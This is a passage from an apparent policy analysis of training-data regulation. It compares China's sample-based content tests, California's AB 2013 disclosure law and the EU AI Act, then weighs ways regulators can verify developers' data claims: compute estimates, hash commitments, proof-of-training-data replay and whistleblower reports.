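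However, a sample of 4,000 would almost certainly miss a few hundred planted documents. The automated check of 10% would include about 25 of 250 planted documents, but the software might not recognise them because an attacker can avoid forbidden keywords. A very large collection could also pass with many unacceptable documents. For example, 4% of the 3.15 billion documents behind Olmo 3 is 126 million.

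The tests measure whether content is acceptable to the Chinese state, not how much it improves a model. The document lists 31 kinds of risk, including incitement to overthrow the state, discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and violations of privacy. An excellent archive of political history might fail, while a collection of train timetables that teaches a model very little might pass. A high pass rate can also mean that a provider has removed the kind of material that Ball and Hackemann want auditors to look for.

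A newer national standard, GB/T 45652-2025, deals specifically with the security of pretraining and fine-tuning data. It took effect in November 2025 and covers the data's collection, processing and evaluation. It is formally a recommended standard, and it too addresses security and lawful content rather than the data's usefulness for training.

The procedure in the Chinese rules is more relevant to the EU than their list of forbidden content. A rule that specifies a random sample, a minimum size and a pass rate is easy to understand and fairly cheap to apply. The Commission could use the same approach to estimate the share of synthetic or biological text in a collection. However, it would have to change the provision that lets providers carry out the assessment themselves or hire someone to do it, because this gives a provider control over the sample on which its own approval depends.

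### California's AB 2013

California relies on public disclosure and does not test the data. AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to post a summary of their training data online. It covers systems released or substantially modified since 2022 and sets no minimum for compute or data size. Some systems used in security, aviation and national defence are exempt.

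The developer must name the sources or owners of the data sets, and state whether the data sets contain copyrighted material or personal information and whether it bought or licensed them. It must also give the period in which it collected the data, describe any cleaning or other processing, and disclose whether it used synthetic data. It can give the number of data points as a general range. The law doesn't define these ranges, so developers can choose ones even wider than the EU's.

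The developer must describe how its data sets further the system's intended purpose. This requirement comes closer to addressing data quality than anything in the EU template, because a claim about quality means little unless it is tied to a purpose. But the developer doesn't have to provide evidence, and for a general chatbot it can simply write that varied text helps the system respond to varied questions.

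xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, sued California over the law in December 2025, arguing that the required disclosures would reveal trade secrets and violate its right to free speech. Any public summary detailed enough to reveal how a developer obtains good data could help its competitors, but a regulator learns very little from a summary that leaves the method out. Confidential disclosure to a public authority avoids some of this conflict, which is one advantage of the EU's technical documentation.

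### Checking a developer's claims

A confidential record is useful only if the regulator can tell whether it is true. The AI Act lets the European Commission request information, evaluate models, require safety measures and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For high-risk AI systems, Article 74 explicitly gives national authorities access to training data sets where they need it. The rules for evaluating general-purpose models mention access to the model and its source code, but not to its training data. The Commission can request additional information to assess compliance, but it is less clear whether inspectors could use this power to search or sample a complete data set.

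An inspector without access to the training data can still check the reported token count against the hardware. The number of tokens is approximately D = C / 6N, where C is the training compute and N is the number of parameters used per token. The inspector can estimate C by multiplying the chip-hours, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they reached, known as utilisation. DeepSeek reported 2.664 million chip-hours for pretraining DeepSeek-V3, which uses 37 billion parameters per token. Its H800 chips have a peak speed of about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second at the usual precision. Erben and colleagues give 20% to 60% as the normal range of utilisation. At 20%, the model could have processed 8.5 trillion tokens, and at 60%, 26 trillion. DeepSeek's reported 14.8 trillion tokens falls within this range and implies a utilisation of about 35%.

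This check would expose a false claim of 1 trillion or 100 trillion tokens. A more precise check requires logs of how heavily the developer used its chips. Erben and colleagues compared estimates based on hardware and on parameters for 23 models and found that they differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Even with perfect logs, regulators could not tell whether the tokens were unique.

A stronger method is to make the developer commit to its data before training. The developer calculates a short digital fingerprint, called a hash, for each document, then combines these into a single hash for the whole collection and gives it to the regulator. The regulator can learn nothing useful about the text from this single hash. If the regulator later asks for document number 4,817,203, the developer must produce a document that fits the original hash, and it cannot realistically forge one. The regulator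 can then choose its own random sample, which solves the main problem with Chinese-style testing.

The hash proves which data set the developer registered, but not that the developer trained the model on it. In 2023 Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a way to check this, called proof of training data. The developer saves copies of the model at different points in training, along with the data and settings used between them. An inspector repeats the training for some randomly chosen intervals and compares the results with the saved copies. Small differences are normal because chips do not always carry out calculations in the same order. The inspector also tests whether each copy predicts recently used text unusually well, since models are temporarily better at predicting text they have just been trained on.

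The chance of catching a false record depends on how many intervals the inspector repeats. If the developer falsified 1% of them, the chance that at least one is in a random selection of k is:

1 − 0.99^k

Repeating 100 intervals gives a 63% chance of including at least one that was falsified, and repeating 300 gives a 95% chance. If the full run had 10,000 intervals and used 10²⁵ FLOP, repeating 300 would take 3 × 10²³ FLOP, which is expensive for a public authority but only 3% of the developer's compute. These percentages also hold only if the inspector recognises every falsified interval. A change to a few hundred documents might be confined to a single interval, or be too small to distinguish from normal variation.

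An inspector with access only to the finished model can do much less. If the model reproduces long passages of a book, the book was almost certainly in its training data, either directly or as quotations in other documents. If it doesn't, the book may still have been there, because models never memorise most of their training data. Other tests use the model's predictions to infer whether it was trained on a particular document, but Duan and colleagues found in 2024 that such tests did barely better than guessing for most of the language models and types of text they tried. If the developer claims to have removed a whole hazardous subject, an inspector can learn more by fine-tuning the model on that subject and measuring how quickly it recovers the knowledge.

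Some researchers want chips to record training, so that a developer could not secretly run a different job from the one it reported. Erben and colleagues think this could be highly effective, but the technology did not exist when they wrote in 2025, and the approach would require governments, chipmakers and cloud companies around the world to cooperate.

The Commission can already get evidence from employees. The AI Office and national authorities have introduced tools for complaints and whistleblowing with confidentiality protections, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. An engineer may know that a company repeated a small data set many times during training, switched off a biosecurity filter or trained on a competitor's output. Such a report would not prove the claim, but the AI Office could use it to decide which documents to request and which part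 of the training to check.
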